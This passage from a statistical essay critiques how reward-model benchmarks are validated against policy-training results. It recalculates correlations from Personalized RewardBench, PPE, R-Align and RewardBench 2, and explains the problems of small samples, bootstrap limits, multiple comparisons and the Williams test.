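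With six models, Spearman's coefficient must be at least 0.886 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. The formula reduces to ρ = 1 − S/35, where S is the sum of squared rank differences. Of the 720 possible orderings, one matches the metric perfectly (S = 0), five swap one pair of neighbours (S = 2), and six swap two separate pairs of neighbours (S = 4). These twelve orderings give a ρ of at least 0.886, so the probability of reaching that value by chance is 1.7%, or 3.3% when equally strong negative correlations are counted. The next value down, 0.829, has a two-sided probability of 5.8%.

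With only five models, a ranking must be perfect to pass the two-sided test. In the worked example of OnlineStatBook's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)*, five of the 120 orderings give a ρ of at least 0.90, so the one-sided probability is 4.2% and the two-sided probability is 8.4%. With four models, even a perfect ranking fails the two-sided test. The table shows the smallest significant ρ for several pool sizes, taken from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*.

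| Reward models | Two-sided 5% test | One-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 6 | 0.886 | 0.829 |
| 7 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
| 8 | 0.738 | 0.643 |
| 9 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.564 |
| 12 | 0.587 | 0.503 |
| 17 | 0.488 | 0.414 |
| 30 | 0.362 | 0.306 |

The one-sided test is reasonable for a validation study, since a negative correlation would count as a failure, but the researchers should choose it before they see the results. They should also be careful where they look up the threshold, because Ramsey (1989) warned in *Critical Values for Spearman's Rank Order Correlation* that introductory textbooks contained inaccurate tables. They can avoid this problem by using software such as the R package described in CRAN's *Spearman's Rank Correlation Test*, which uses the exact distribution for up to 22 observations.

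The permutation test can only rule out a correlation of zero. A ρ of 0.886 from six models is significant, but its approximate interval runs from 0.07 to 0.99. Significant correlations from small studies also tend to be overestimates. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study with six models must observe at least 0.886 to find a significant positive correlation.

### Sample sizes for detection and for precision

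The power of a test is the probability that it detects a correlation that really exists. Fisher's scale gives a simple formula for the number of reward models needed:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh R)² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% threshold and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. For a true correlation of 0.7, atanh R is 0.867, so n is (2.80/0.867)² + 3, or about 14. The table also shows the approximate power of smaller pools.

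| True correlation | Power with 6 models | Power with 10 | Power with 17 | Models needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 13% | 21% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 31% | 54% | 29 |
| 0.7 | 32% | 63% | 90% | 14 |

A quick way to check these sample sizes is the rule that 8/r² observations give at least 80% power, from *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, a statistics page by the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU. The rule gives 17, 32 and 89 for the three correlations, slightly more than the formula does.

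A study of six reward models would miss a true correlation of 0.7 about two times in three, so failing to find one is weak evidence against the metric. All the figures here refer to the correlation between measured scores. Noise in the policy results lowers that correlation and raises the number of models required.

Detecting a correlation is easier than measuring it. To plan for an interval of total width w, Bonett and Wright start from the approximation

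n = 4(1 − r²)² (1.96/w)² + 3

For a correlation of 0.7, the approximation gives 28 models for an interval width of 0.4 and 103 for a width of 0.2. The exact requirements are 30 and 105, because Fisher's interval is a little wider than the approximate one. For Spearman's coefficient, the requirements are 36 and 129. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many models.

The number of reward models needed also depends on the expected correlation. For a confidence interval 0.2 wide, Bonett and Wright give 219 observations at a Pearson correlation of 0.5, but only 20 at 0.9. A researcher who isn't sure what correlation to expect should plan for the lowest plausible value.

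These sample sizes are easier to reach with best-of-n than with policy training. Malik and colleagues evaluated 113 reward models with best-of-n, which would be enough for a confidence interval of width 0.2 around a Pearson correlation of 0.7 if the models were independent. Their 17 PPO results are enough to detect such a correlation, but not to tell a mediocre metric from an excellent one.

### Six reward models and a correlation of 0.37

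*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models prefer answers that meet an individual user's criteria. To validate the benchmark, the team used a small sample of six reward models from two families. They trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with PPO using each reward model, and a larger Qwen model then judged each policy's answers against the users' criteria.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy on the new benchmark and PPO results was 0.37, compared with 0.03 for personalized preference pairs based on Chatbot Arena and 0.14 for pairs based on the PRISM dataset. The paper concludes that accuracy on the new benchmark is "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy.

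The published scores are enough to recalculate the 0.37. Accuracy and PPO score in the table are averages over the benchmark's three subject areas.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Rank | PPO score | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 1 | 0.333 | 1 | 0 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5 | 2 | 0.142 | 4 | 4 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9 | 3 | 0.165 | 3 | 0 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8 | 4 | 0.093 | 5 | 1 |
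| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 5 | 0.077 | 6 | 1 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 6 | 0.329 | 2 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 22, so ρ is 1 − 22/35 = 0.37. For the rival benchmarks, the sums must be 30 and 34. The approximate intervals for the three correlations overlap almost completely:

| Benchmark | Spearman's ρ with PPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.37 | −0.65 to 0.92 |
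| PRISM pairs | 0.14 | −0.76 to 0.86 |
| Chatbot Arena pairs | 0.03 | −0.80 to 0.82 |

In the exact test, 179 of the 720 possible orderings give a correlation of at least 0.37. A benchmark that ranked the reward models at random would do this well about a quarter of the time.

Very few rank changes separate the three results. If InternLM2-7B swapped places with Skywork-V2-8B on the benchmark, and Skywork-V2-3B with InternLM2-20B, the correlation would fall from 0.37 to 0.14. If InternLM2-7B, now second, then swapped places with Skywork-V2-1B, in third, the correlation would fall to 0.03.

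The result is just as sensitive to small differences in PPO scores. The two best policies score 0.333 and 0.329, and reversing their order would lower the new benchmark's correlation to 0.09. The other benchmarks' correlations would also change, rising or falling depending on how each benchmark ranks the two corresponding reward models.

The correlation also changes greatly when a single reward model is removed. InternLM2-1.8B has by far the lowest accuracy but produced the second-best policy, and it accounts for 16 of the 22 points in the sum of squared rank differences. Removing it raises the correlation to 0.90, while removing InternLM2-7B instead lowers it to −0.10. I see no reason in the data to discard either model, and a correlation this sensitive to one model cannot support a general claim about the metric.

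The paper also reports measures of agreement that look more impressive, such as normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives most of the weight to the top of a ranking. The new benchmark's NDCG is 0.93, compared with 0.70 for PRISM and 0.66 for Chatbot Arena. In the version used here, the best model has a weight of 63, the second-best 31, and the worst 1. Any ranking that puts the best model, InternLM2-7B, first therefore scores at least 0.90, however it orders the other five, and any ranking that doesn't scores less than 0.88. The 0.93 mostly reflects putting that one model first, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

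The new benchmark again has the higher correlation in the best-of-n results, at 0.26 compared with 0.09 for both rivals. These results come from the same six reward models, so they are not an independent confirmation. The new benchmark also has an advantage over its rivals because the policies answered its own questions and the judge applied the same personal criteria that define its preference pairs. The study is compatible with the new benchmark being better, but nearly as compatible with no difference.

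### What a thousand test items establish

In an appendix, *Personalized RewardBench* addresses the possible objection that six reward models are too few. It gives a 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, for each reward model's accuracy in each subject area. Each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand preference pairs, so the intervals extend only about 3 percentage points either way. The paper presents these intervals as confirmation that the rankings are statistically robust.

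The intervals do usefully show that the accuracy of these six reward models would not change much on new questions of the same kind. InternLM2-1.8B scored 55.9% on society and culture, with an interval from 52.9% to 58.8%, while every other model's interval there starts above 64%, so its last place on the benchmark is unlikely to change.

The order of the models in the middle is less certain. On the same questions, the intervals of InternLM2-20B and all three Skywork models overlap. Their averages over the three areas lie within 2.6 points of one another, and each is uncertain by about 1.8 points either way. Skywork-V2-1B leads Skywork-V2-3B by only 0.1 points. Overlapping intervals don't establish a ranking, but they also don't prove that two models are equally good, particularly when both answered the same questions.

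The Wilson intervals also cover only the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, not the uncertainty in the PPO scores it is correlated with.

Extra test items add no data points to the correlation. Even if the team knew every accuracy and every policy's quality exactly, the interval for the correlation across reward models in general would still run from about −0.65 to 0.92. The team would have to test more reward models to find out whether the pattern holds beyond these six.

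### Resampling models, items or both

Researchers who study automatic scoring of summaries and translations faced this problem years earlier. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that these scores and reward models do nearly the same job, and that researchers in the two fields repeat each other's mistakes because they rarely read each other's work. Fewer than 10% of citations are between the two fields. The statistical methods used to study automatic scores also work for reward models, with small changes.

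*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) studies how well automatic scores of summaries agree with human judgements. The data form two tables, one of automatic scores and one of human scores, in which each row is a summarization system and each column is a document. Averaging each row gives every system one automatic score and one human score, and the correlation between these averages across systems measures how well the two kinds of score agree.

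They calculated confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing from the existing data with replacement. A computer draws a new dataset of the original size, in which some entries appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the correlation. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With two-dimensional data, there are three ways to draw:

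- Resampling systems (rows) shows how the correlation might change with other systems and the same documents.
- Resampling documents (columns) shows how it might change with other documents and the same systems.
- Resampling both covers a new study with other systems and other documents.

In a reward model study, the reward models correspond to the systems and the test items to the documents. But a benchmark and a policy evaluation normally use different items, so a researcher should resample the two sets separately. None of the three methods captures random variation in training unless the study repeats the training runs.

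To compare the methods, Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and documents of three datasets into random halves. They calculated a 95% interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half, repeating this 1,000 times. The table gives the share of successes for one automatic score, QAEval. The column headings show how many systems each interval was based on.

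| Method | 29 systems | 8 systems | About 12 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's interval | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Resampling documents | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resampling systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resampling both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Deutsch and colleagues wanted their intervals to contain the second half's correlation 95% of the time, and concluded that resampling both systems and documents works best. That target suits predicting the result of the next study, but it is too strict for an interval meant to contain the true correlation, because the second half's correlation has its own sampling error. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one, so a correct 95% interval should contain the second estimate only about 83% of the time. By this standard, Fisher's interval did well with eight and 12 systems, and the intervals from resampling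 both were somewhat too wide. Resampling only documents, which measures the same kind of uncertainty as the Wilson intervals, fell short by either standard.

Resampling both gave wide intervals even in these relatively large datasets. For ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference, the interval for Kendall's τ was 0.49 to 0.74 across 58 systems. In a dataset with 16 systems, the interval was −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 may order from 9% to 54% of system pairs wrongly.

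In a follow-up, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) tested whether more items can compensate for few systems. They computed the automatic scores on 11,490 documents instead of 100, while the human judgements still covered 100. In the two datasets, with 16 and 25 systems, the intervals from resampling documents became 51% and 16% narrower on average. The intervals from resampling systems narrowed by only 1% and 6%, as expected, because that method holds the documents fixed.

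The intervals from resampling both systems and documents are the most informative here, and they shrank by 14% and 12%. Interval width is roughly proportional to 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of systems, so about five to seven more systems would have had the same effect as the 11,390 additional documents. Using all the documents still made sense because a program did the scoring, so they took little extra work.

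Recent studies still resample only the items. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) tests the stability of its rankings by drawing different inputs while keeping the set of systems fixed. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) also resamples only items when it checks whether a shortened benchmark ranks 14 language models like the full version. It reports a Spearman correlation of 0.915 with an interval of 0.81 to 0.99, and it states clearly that the models were held fixed. An interval for other models of the same kind would run from approximately 0.69 to 0.98. Both intervals are legitimate, and the statement lets readers see that the published one applies only to the 14 models tested.

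### The bootstrap with fewer than ten models

Bootstrapping can't make up for a small pool, because it redraws only the reward models already in the study. A sample of six draws from six reward models contains four different ones on average, and about a quarter of such samples contain three or fewer. If a sample contains only two different models, the correlation is always exactly 1 or −1, unless the two are tied.

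The results of *Personalized RewardBench* show the effect. Drawing six times with replacement from its six reward models gives 6⁶ = 46,656 possible samples, few enough to compute the correlation for every one. About 16% of these samples give a correlation of exactly 1 because they happen to leave out models that break the pattern. The middle 95% of the correlations run from −0.81 to 1.00. A correlation of 1.00 is impossible if the scores are accurate, because the benchmark puts some of the six models in the wrong order.

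The bootstrap can also make the result of a small study look more certain than it is. If the metric ranks all six reward models correctly, every bootstrap sample with at least two different models gives a correlation of 1, so the interval has no width. The exact test is more informative here. It gives a perfect ranking of six models a two-sided p-value of 0.3%, which is good evidence that the metric has some value but doesn't show that the true correlation is 1.

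The tests by Deutsch and colleagues included as few as eight systems, and at that size resampling both systems and inputs was conservative. The tests don't support using the method with six. For a pool of fewer than ten reward models, researchers can publish every model's metric and outcome, the exact permutation probability, and the range of correlations obtained by leaving out one model at a time. In the example above, that range is −0.10 to 0.90, which is too wide for a developer to rely on the correlation of 0.37.

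## What happens when many metrics are compared on the same few models?

The confidence intervals in the last section assume that the researchers chose their metric before they saw any results. Many validation studies instead calculate dozens of metrics for the same few reward models, correlate each one with the policies' results, and report the highest correlation. That number is too high on average, because picking the highest correlation favors metrics whose correlations were raised by chance. Researchers who claim that their metric predicts better than an older one also need to test the difference between the two correlations.

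### Nine policies and 74 correlations

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two datasets. One contains human preferences from Chatbot Arena between pairs of answers from 20 language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts from five standard tests, with 32 responses to each prompt that a program has marked as correct or incorrect.

The team calculated seven metrics on the human preference pairs. One is accuracy, and two use the reward model's choices to rank the 20 language models, then compare that ranking with the users' ranking using Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients. A fourth compares win rates between language models, and the other three (separability, confidence agreement and the Brier score) account for how certain the reward model's ranking is. The team calculated five metrics on the correctness dataset: three summaries of best-of-n results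 with up to 32 responses, a measure of how well the scores separate correct from wrong responses, and accuracy.

To build the policies' training sets, the team randomly drew the rank of the rejected response to each prompt. They used the same draws for every reward model, so the training sets differed only because the reward models scored the responses differently.

The main results are two grids of correlations with the policies' Arena scores. The human preference grid has seven metrics in seven prompt categories, and the correctness grid has five metrics on five tests. That makes 49 + 25 = 74 correlations, all calculated from the same nine policies. The paper also discusses averages over the five tests, and an appendix repeats both grids with Arena scores adjusted for answer length and formatting.

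Frick and colleagues give 0.77 as the correlation achieved by their evaluations, without naming a metric or category. As calculated earlier, its 95% interval is 0.22 to 0.95, and that is before any allowance for the search. The published scores are enough to recalculate some of the 74 correlations:

| Metric | Data | Pearson's r with Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All human preference pairs | 0.71 |
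| Accuracy | Human preference, coding | 0.79 |
| Accuracy | Human preference, mathematics | 0.57 |
| Accuracy | Correctness, mathematics (MATH) | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | Correctness, programming (MBPP-Plus) | 0.41 |
| Accuracy | Correctness, instruction following (IFEval) | 0.16 |
| Spearman ranking of 20 language models | All human preference pairs | −0.05 |

Mathematics has the highest correlation of the five correctness tests but the lowest of the six human preference prompt categories for which the paper also combines scores. Coding has the highest of those six. This reversal for mathematics could have a real cause, but one like it would often occur by chance with nine data points.

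Most researchers would have named accuracy on all human preference pairs as their metric in advance. Its correlation of 0.71 has an interval of 0.08 to 0.93. The correlation also depends heavily on Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which have the two highest accuracies and produced the two best policies. Across the other seven reward models, it is 0.28. Four of the nine PPE authors also helped to develop the Athene models. The voters did not know which policy they were judging, so this shared authorship is not a sign of biased votes. However, the main evidence for the metric comes from one family of reward models.

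Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy predicts better than the ranking metrics because it is measured on each pair of responses separately. Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, comes closest to the users' ranking of the 20 language models, yet it has the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and its policy tied for second-lowest. The explanation is plausible because training compares individual responses, but the team proposed it after seeing the correlations.

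The team also tried combining categories by quantile instead of by average. They standardized each reward model's scores in six categories and took a quantile of the six, where the 0 quantile is the model's worst category and the 1 quantile is its best. The correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80, at a low quantile, and lower quantiles also gave higher correlations for all the other human preference metrics except separability. Frick and colleagues infer that a weakness in any one area matters because the policy can exploit it during training. This explanation fits PPO better than their own experiment, in which the reward models labelled a fixed set of responses before DPO began. The policy therefore could not find and exploit weaknesses during training, although wrong labels in a weak area could still have harmed it.

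With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has an interval of 0.29 to 0.96, almost the same as the interval for 0.77. The agreement between metrics adds little evidence, because they all use the same nine Arena scores and largely the same preference pairs.

### Why RewardBench had a negative correlation

Frick and colleagues also report that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores of the nine policies. They conclude that RewardBench no longer predicts training results among top reward models. But they had chosen the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and this choice by itself weakens the correlation.

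Selecting high scorers narrows the spread of the metric without reducing the other influences on the outcome. If the correlation among all reward models is R, and selection shrinks the standard deviation of the metric to a fraction u of its original value, the correlation in the selected pool is

uR / √(u²R² + 1 − R²)

If R is 0.7 and u is 0.3, the result is 0.28. About a quarter of studies that draw nine reward models from such a group would find a negative correlation by chance, even though the benchmark works well over the full range.

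The choice of pool may also have pushed the correlation below zero. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a blog post about the same study, gives popularity as a second selection criterion. A reward model with a mediocre benchmark score is more likely to become popular if it works well in practice. A pool that admits reward models for either reason can therefore show a negative correlation that doesn't exist among reward models in general. Alternatively, developers may have tuned their reward models to RewardBench, so that high scores no longer indicated much about quality. Nine policies are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

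The comparison with PPE would also have put RewardBench at a disadvantage even if both benchmarks were equally good. The selection narrowed the range of RewardBench scores directly, but it narrowed the range of PPE scores only to the extent that the two sets of scores are correlated.

### The best of 74 useless metrics

Suppose that none of the 74 metrics had any connection with the quality of the policies. With nine reward models, a single useless metric has a probability of 0.76% of reaching a correlation of 0.77. If p is the probability for one metric, the probability that at least one of k independent metrics gets that far is

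1 − (1 − p)^k

For 74 metrics, this is 1 − 0.9924^74, or 43%. The best correlation would be at least 0.76 in half of all such studies.

The 74 correlations are not independent, though, because many of the metrics measure nearly the same thing. The last two rows of the table assume that every pair of metrics has the same correlation across reward models, 0.5 in one row and 0.8 in the other. The values in these rows are approximate.

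| Useless metrics tried on nine reward models | Median of the highest r | Value exceeded in 5% of studies | Chance of 0.77 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.8% |
| 10, independent | 0.54 | 0.80 | 7% |
| 74, independent | 0.76 | 0.89 | 43% |
| 74, correlated at 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 17% |
| 74, correlated at 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 7% |

When the metrics are similar, the search has fewer independent chances to succeed. If they correlate with one another at 0.8, trying 74 of them is about as likely to produce a 0.77 as trying ten independent metrics.

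The correlations between PPE metrics vary more than those in any single row of the table. Across the nine reward models, accuracy on all preference pairs has a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on the coding pairs, but only 0.19 with the Spearman ranking metric. The chance of finding a correlation as high as 0.77 among 74 useless metrics is therefore probably between 7% and 43%. For a single useless metric chosen in advance, the chance would be below 1%.

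The PPE metrics may still be useful. Accuracy on human preferences was an obvious candidate from the start, and its correlation was positive in all six categories. But searching through many metrics inflates the correlation even for a metric that works, so the true correlation is probably lower than 0.77.

### Testing the difference between two correlations

Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, pointed out that machine translation papers generally introduced new quality scores without testing whether the improvement in correlation was significant.

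Finding that only one metric's correlation differs significantly from zero does not show that this metric is better than the others. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, explain why this common inference is a fallacy. With nine reward models, a Pearson correlation must reach 0.67 to be significant in a two-sided test. Correlations of 0.68 and 0.65 are practically equal, but only the first would be significant.

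The usual test for two independent correlations doesn't work either, because both metrics are correlated with the same outcome on the same reward models. If one policy scores unusually well by luck, it affects both correlations. The Williams test allows for this by including the correlation between the two metrics:

t = (r₁ − r₂) · √[ (n − 3)(1 + r₁₂) / (2D + r̄²(1 − r₁₂)³(n − 3)/(n − 1)) ]

D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

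Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two metrics with the outcome, r̄ is their average, r₁₂ is the correlation between the metrics, and n is the number of reward models. The result is compared with Student's t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. Steiger's test is a similar alternative that first applies Fisher's z-transformation to both correlations.

The two most different metrics in the PPE table are accuracy on all preference pairs, which has a correlation of 0.71 with the Arena scores, and the Spearman ranking metric, which has a correlation of −0.05 with them. The correlation between the two metrics is 0.19.

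1. D = 1 − 0.504 − 0.003 − 0.036 − 0.013 = 0.444.
2. The average of the two correlations is 0.33, so the second term in the denominator is 0.109 × 0.531 × 6/8 = 0.043. The whole denominator is 0.888 + 0.043 = 0.931.
3. The numerator under the root is 6 × 1.19 = 7.14, and √(7.14/0.931) = 2.77.
4. The difference between the correlations is 0.76, so t = 0.76 × 2.77 = 2.10.

With six degrees of freedom, t must reach 2.45 to be significant at the 5% level, and the p-value here is 0.08. A test on nine reward models therefore can't reliably distinguish a metric with a correlation of 0.71 from one with almost none, even before correcting for having chosen the most extreme pair.

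*Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable* (García‐Pérez, 2024) compared ten tests of this kind in simulations and found the Williams test the most accurate overall. The simulations used samples of 20 to 200, so the p-values for seven or nine reward models are only approximate. No test was reliable for every kind of non-normal data, and the Williams test found far too many false differences when all the variables were strongly skewed.

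#### Metrics that agree closely

Accuracy on the coding pairs correlates at 0.79 with the Arena scores, compared with 0.71 for accuracy on all pairs. The two metrics correlate at 0.96 with each other. The Williams test gives t = 1.24 and p = 0.26, so there is no good evidence that coding pairs predict better.

A difference of a given size is easier to detect when the two metrics agree closely, because chance affects both in nearly the same way. Detecting a true difference between 0.79 and 0.71 with 80% power would take about 34 reward models if the metrics had a correlation of 0.96 with each other, but about 260 if that correlation were 0.6.

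The difficulty is that two closely related metrics can't differ much in how well they predict. If the first has a correlation of r₁ with the outcome, the second must lie between

r₁₂r₁ − √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₁²)) and r₁₂r₁ + √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₁²))

If one metric has a correlation of r₁ = 0.71 with the policy results and r₁₂ = 0.99 with a second metric, the second metric's correlation with the results must be between 0.60 and 0.80. If r₁₂ is 0.5 instead, that correlation can be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.96. A team that refines its metric slightly is therefore looking for a small improvement, which a small pool of models will rarely detect. It may be better to choose whichever of the two metrics takes fewer resources to compute than to claim that one predicts better.

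### R-Align and the seven reward models behind 0.95

*R-Align* reports a much larger difference between two metrics. It studies generative reward models, which write out their reasons before they choose between two responses. Such a model can choose the right response for a bad reason. In one example, the better response comforts a user after a failed presentation, but the reward model prefers it for its bulleted list.

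Label accuracy counts every correct choice, while the new metric, the F-Score, counts a correct choice only if the reasons also match a reference explanation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preference data, the F-Score correlated at 0.947 with the results of policy training, compared with 0.366 for label accuracy.

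The team trained the policies with PPO, starting from Qwen3-8B, and averaged each policy's scores on eight tests. The results table covers six reward models, but the correlations also include RRM-32B, whose average is missing from the table. Assuming an average of about 54.8 for its policy reproduces five of the six published correlations, so the correlations were almost certainly computed on seven reward models.

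| Reward model | Training by the *R-Align* team | Label accuracy (%) | F-Score (%) | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| GenRM-RLVR-8B | On labels only | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| GenRM-R-Align-8B | On labels and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| GenRM-RLVR-14B | On labels only | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| GenRM-R-Align-14B | On labels and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
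| RRM-32B | None | 74.7 | 30.6 | about 54.8 |

The researchers trained four of the seven reward models themselves, two of them with the method the paper introduces. That method rewards a model only when both its choice and its reasons are right, which is what the F-Score measures. The training data also used reference explanations from the same source, Gemini 3 Pro. These two models were therefore almost certain to have high F-Scores.

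With seven reward models, the 95% interval is 0.68 to 0.99 for the F-Score and −0.53 to 0.88 for label accuracy. The two metrics correlate at 0.26 with each other, so the Williams test gives t = 2.47 with four degrees of freedom (p = 0.07). The difference falls just short of significance, even though it looks large.

Most of the difference comes from RRM-32B, which has middling label accuracy and the lowest F-Score, and produces the worst policy. Without it, the correlation for label accuracy rises from 0.37 to 0.81, the correlation for the F-Score falls from 0.95 to 0.90, and the p-value for the difference becomes 0.61. The same happens on the paper's other two benchmarks, where the correlations without RRM-32B are 0.66 for label accuracy and 0.81 for the F-Score on RewardBench 2, and 0.65 and 0.92 on the PPE preference pairs.

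RRM-32B also influenced the design of the metric. The paper begins by comparing it with Qwen3-14B, which had similar label accuracy but produced a very different policy. The researchers examined the two models' reasons, found that RRM-32B's were worse, and built the F-Score to capture the difference. They then included both models in the pool used to validate the F-Score. Because these two models suggested the metric, they will naturally support it and shouldn't also count as a test of it.

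Excluding the two models trained with the new method as well leaves four. Among these, label accuracy correlates at 0.92 with the policy results and the F-Score at 0.42. Four reward models are far too few to conclude that label accuracy is better, but the reversal shows how much the original result depends on the three excluded models.

The paper also contains evidence for the F-Score that is better than the correlation. For each size of reward model, the team compared training on labels only with training on labels and reasons, keeping the other settings the same. At 14 billion parameters, adding reasons raised label accuracy by only 0.8 points but the F-Score by 13.9, and the policy average rose from 59.4 to 61.7. At 8 billion parameters, the policy average rose from 57.6 to 59.7. These results suggest that better reasons lead to better policies, because the researchers deliberately changed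 the reward model's training and label accuracy hardly changed. However, the team made only two such comparisons, and they don't show whether the F-Score can rank reward models from other developers.

### Naming one metric in advance

The easiest remedy is to choose one primary metric before training any policies. The researchers publicly register a dated plan that specifies the metric, the data, the way of combining categories, the outcome, the correlation coefficient and the rules for excluding a reward model. They can still calculate other metrics, but they report those results as exploratory.

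Preregistration takes no extra computation, but the team may choose the wrong metric. If Frick and colleagues had registered the Spearman ranking metric, their main result would have been a correlation of about zero, and accuracy would have been a promising metric to test in the next study. A team can reduce this risk by using best-of-n results, which take little computation, to choose the metric and saving policy training for the test. The chosen metric could still fail, because best-of-n results don't always carry over to training.

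The plan should also name any older metric that the new one is meant to beat. For example, *Comparison of Reachable Workspace Capacity to Real-World Arm Use Performance*, a study of stroke patients, specified three pairs of correlations to compare, converted the data to ranks, and applied the Williams test to each pair. It then adjusted the three p-values together and bootstrapped an interval for each difference by resampling whole patients. In a validation study, each reward model would take the place of a patient.

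### Correcting for the number of metrics

Researchers who want to test several metrics can use a stricter significance threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of even one false positive to at most 5%. The table shows how this affects two-sided tests, and its last two columns give the number of reward models needed for 80% power.

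| Metrics tested | Smallest significant r with 9 models | Models needed if the true correlation is 0.7 | Models needed if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 14 | 29 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 19 | 42 |
| 74 | 0.91 | 27 | 63 |

Neither 0.77 nor 0.80 would be significant after a correction for 74 metrics. Testing all 74 metrics instead of one roughly doubles the number of policies to train. Testing a shortlist of five metrics adds only about five policies if the true correlation is 0.7.

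The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when metrics resemble one another. A permutation test allows for the resemblance. The researcher reassigns the nine outcomes to the reward models in every possible order, recalculates all 74 correlations each time, and records the highest. A computer can go through all 362,880 orderings. The metrics stay attached to their reward models, which preserves the correlations between them. The corrected p-value is the share of orderings in which the highest correlation is at least as large as the one observed. The test needs only the published scores and no further training, but it must cover every metric that the researchers tried, including quantiles and other combinations that they later dropped.

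The stroke study used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It is more lenient than Bonferroni and suits a search for several promising metrics to test further. It is too lenient for a claim about the single best metric, because it allows some of the significant results to be false positives.

### Confirming the metric on new reward models

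A correction can show that the best metric probably has some predictive value, but the reported correlation is still inflated. To get an unbiased estimate, researchers need reward models that were not used to choose the metric. They select a metric on one group of reward models, fix every detail of it, and then calculate its correlation once on a separate group.

Splitting a pool of nine reward models would leave too few in either group. With four held out, even a perfect ranking isn't significant in a two-sided test. A one-sided test with 80% power for a true correlation of 0.7 needs about 12 new reward models. For a study like PPE, this means training 12 more policies and collecting about 2,000 comparisons by human voters for each policy, which would more than double the cost of the original experiment.

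A smaller follow-up would still be useful. Frick and colleagues calculated their metrics for five more reward models but did not train policies with them. Researchers could record the order that PPE predicts for these five and then train the policies to test it. Some of the five, such as NaiveVerbosityModel, scored poorly on most metrics, so a correct prediction would mainly show that the metric screens out bad reward models.

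Other teams' experiments can also serve as a test if their reward models are new. *R-Align* measured label accuracy on the PPE preference pairs, the metric that had worked best in the original study, for seven reward models, none of which was among the original nine. The correlation with policy results was 0.22, but its interval, −0.64 to 0.83, still includes the original 0.77. The experiment isn't an exact replication, because it used generative reward models, PPO and benchmark averages, where PPE had used DPO and human votes.

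## Which reward models should be in the sample?

The correlation between a metric and policy results depends heavily on which reward models a study includes. For 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues published both the score on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, and the result of training a policy with PPO. The correlation between the two is 0.72 across all 17 models, but leaving out three of them changes it to −0.72.

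### RewardBench 2 with best-of-n and with PPO

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The sixth domain uses questions with several correct answers and has its own scoring rule.

For the best-of-n experiment, Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one response per prompt. A reward model's average benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with its average test result. If the 113 models were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.82 to 0.91. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The team also tried generating responses with stronger models, but too many of the 16 were correct, so the reward models had few chances to pick a wrong one.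 Using the weaker model makes differences between reward models easier to measure, but a developer whose policy already answers most prompts correctly should expect a correlation below 0.87.

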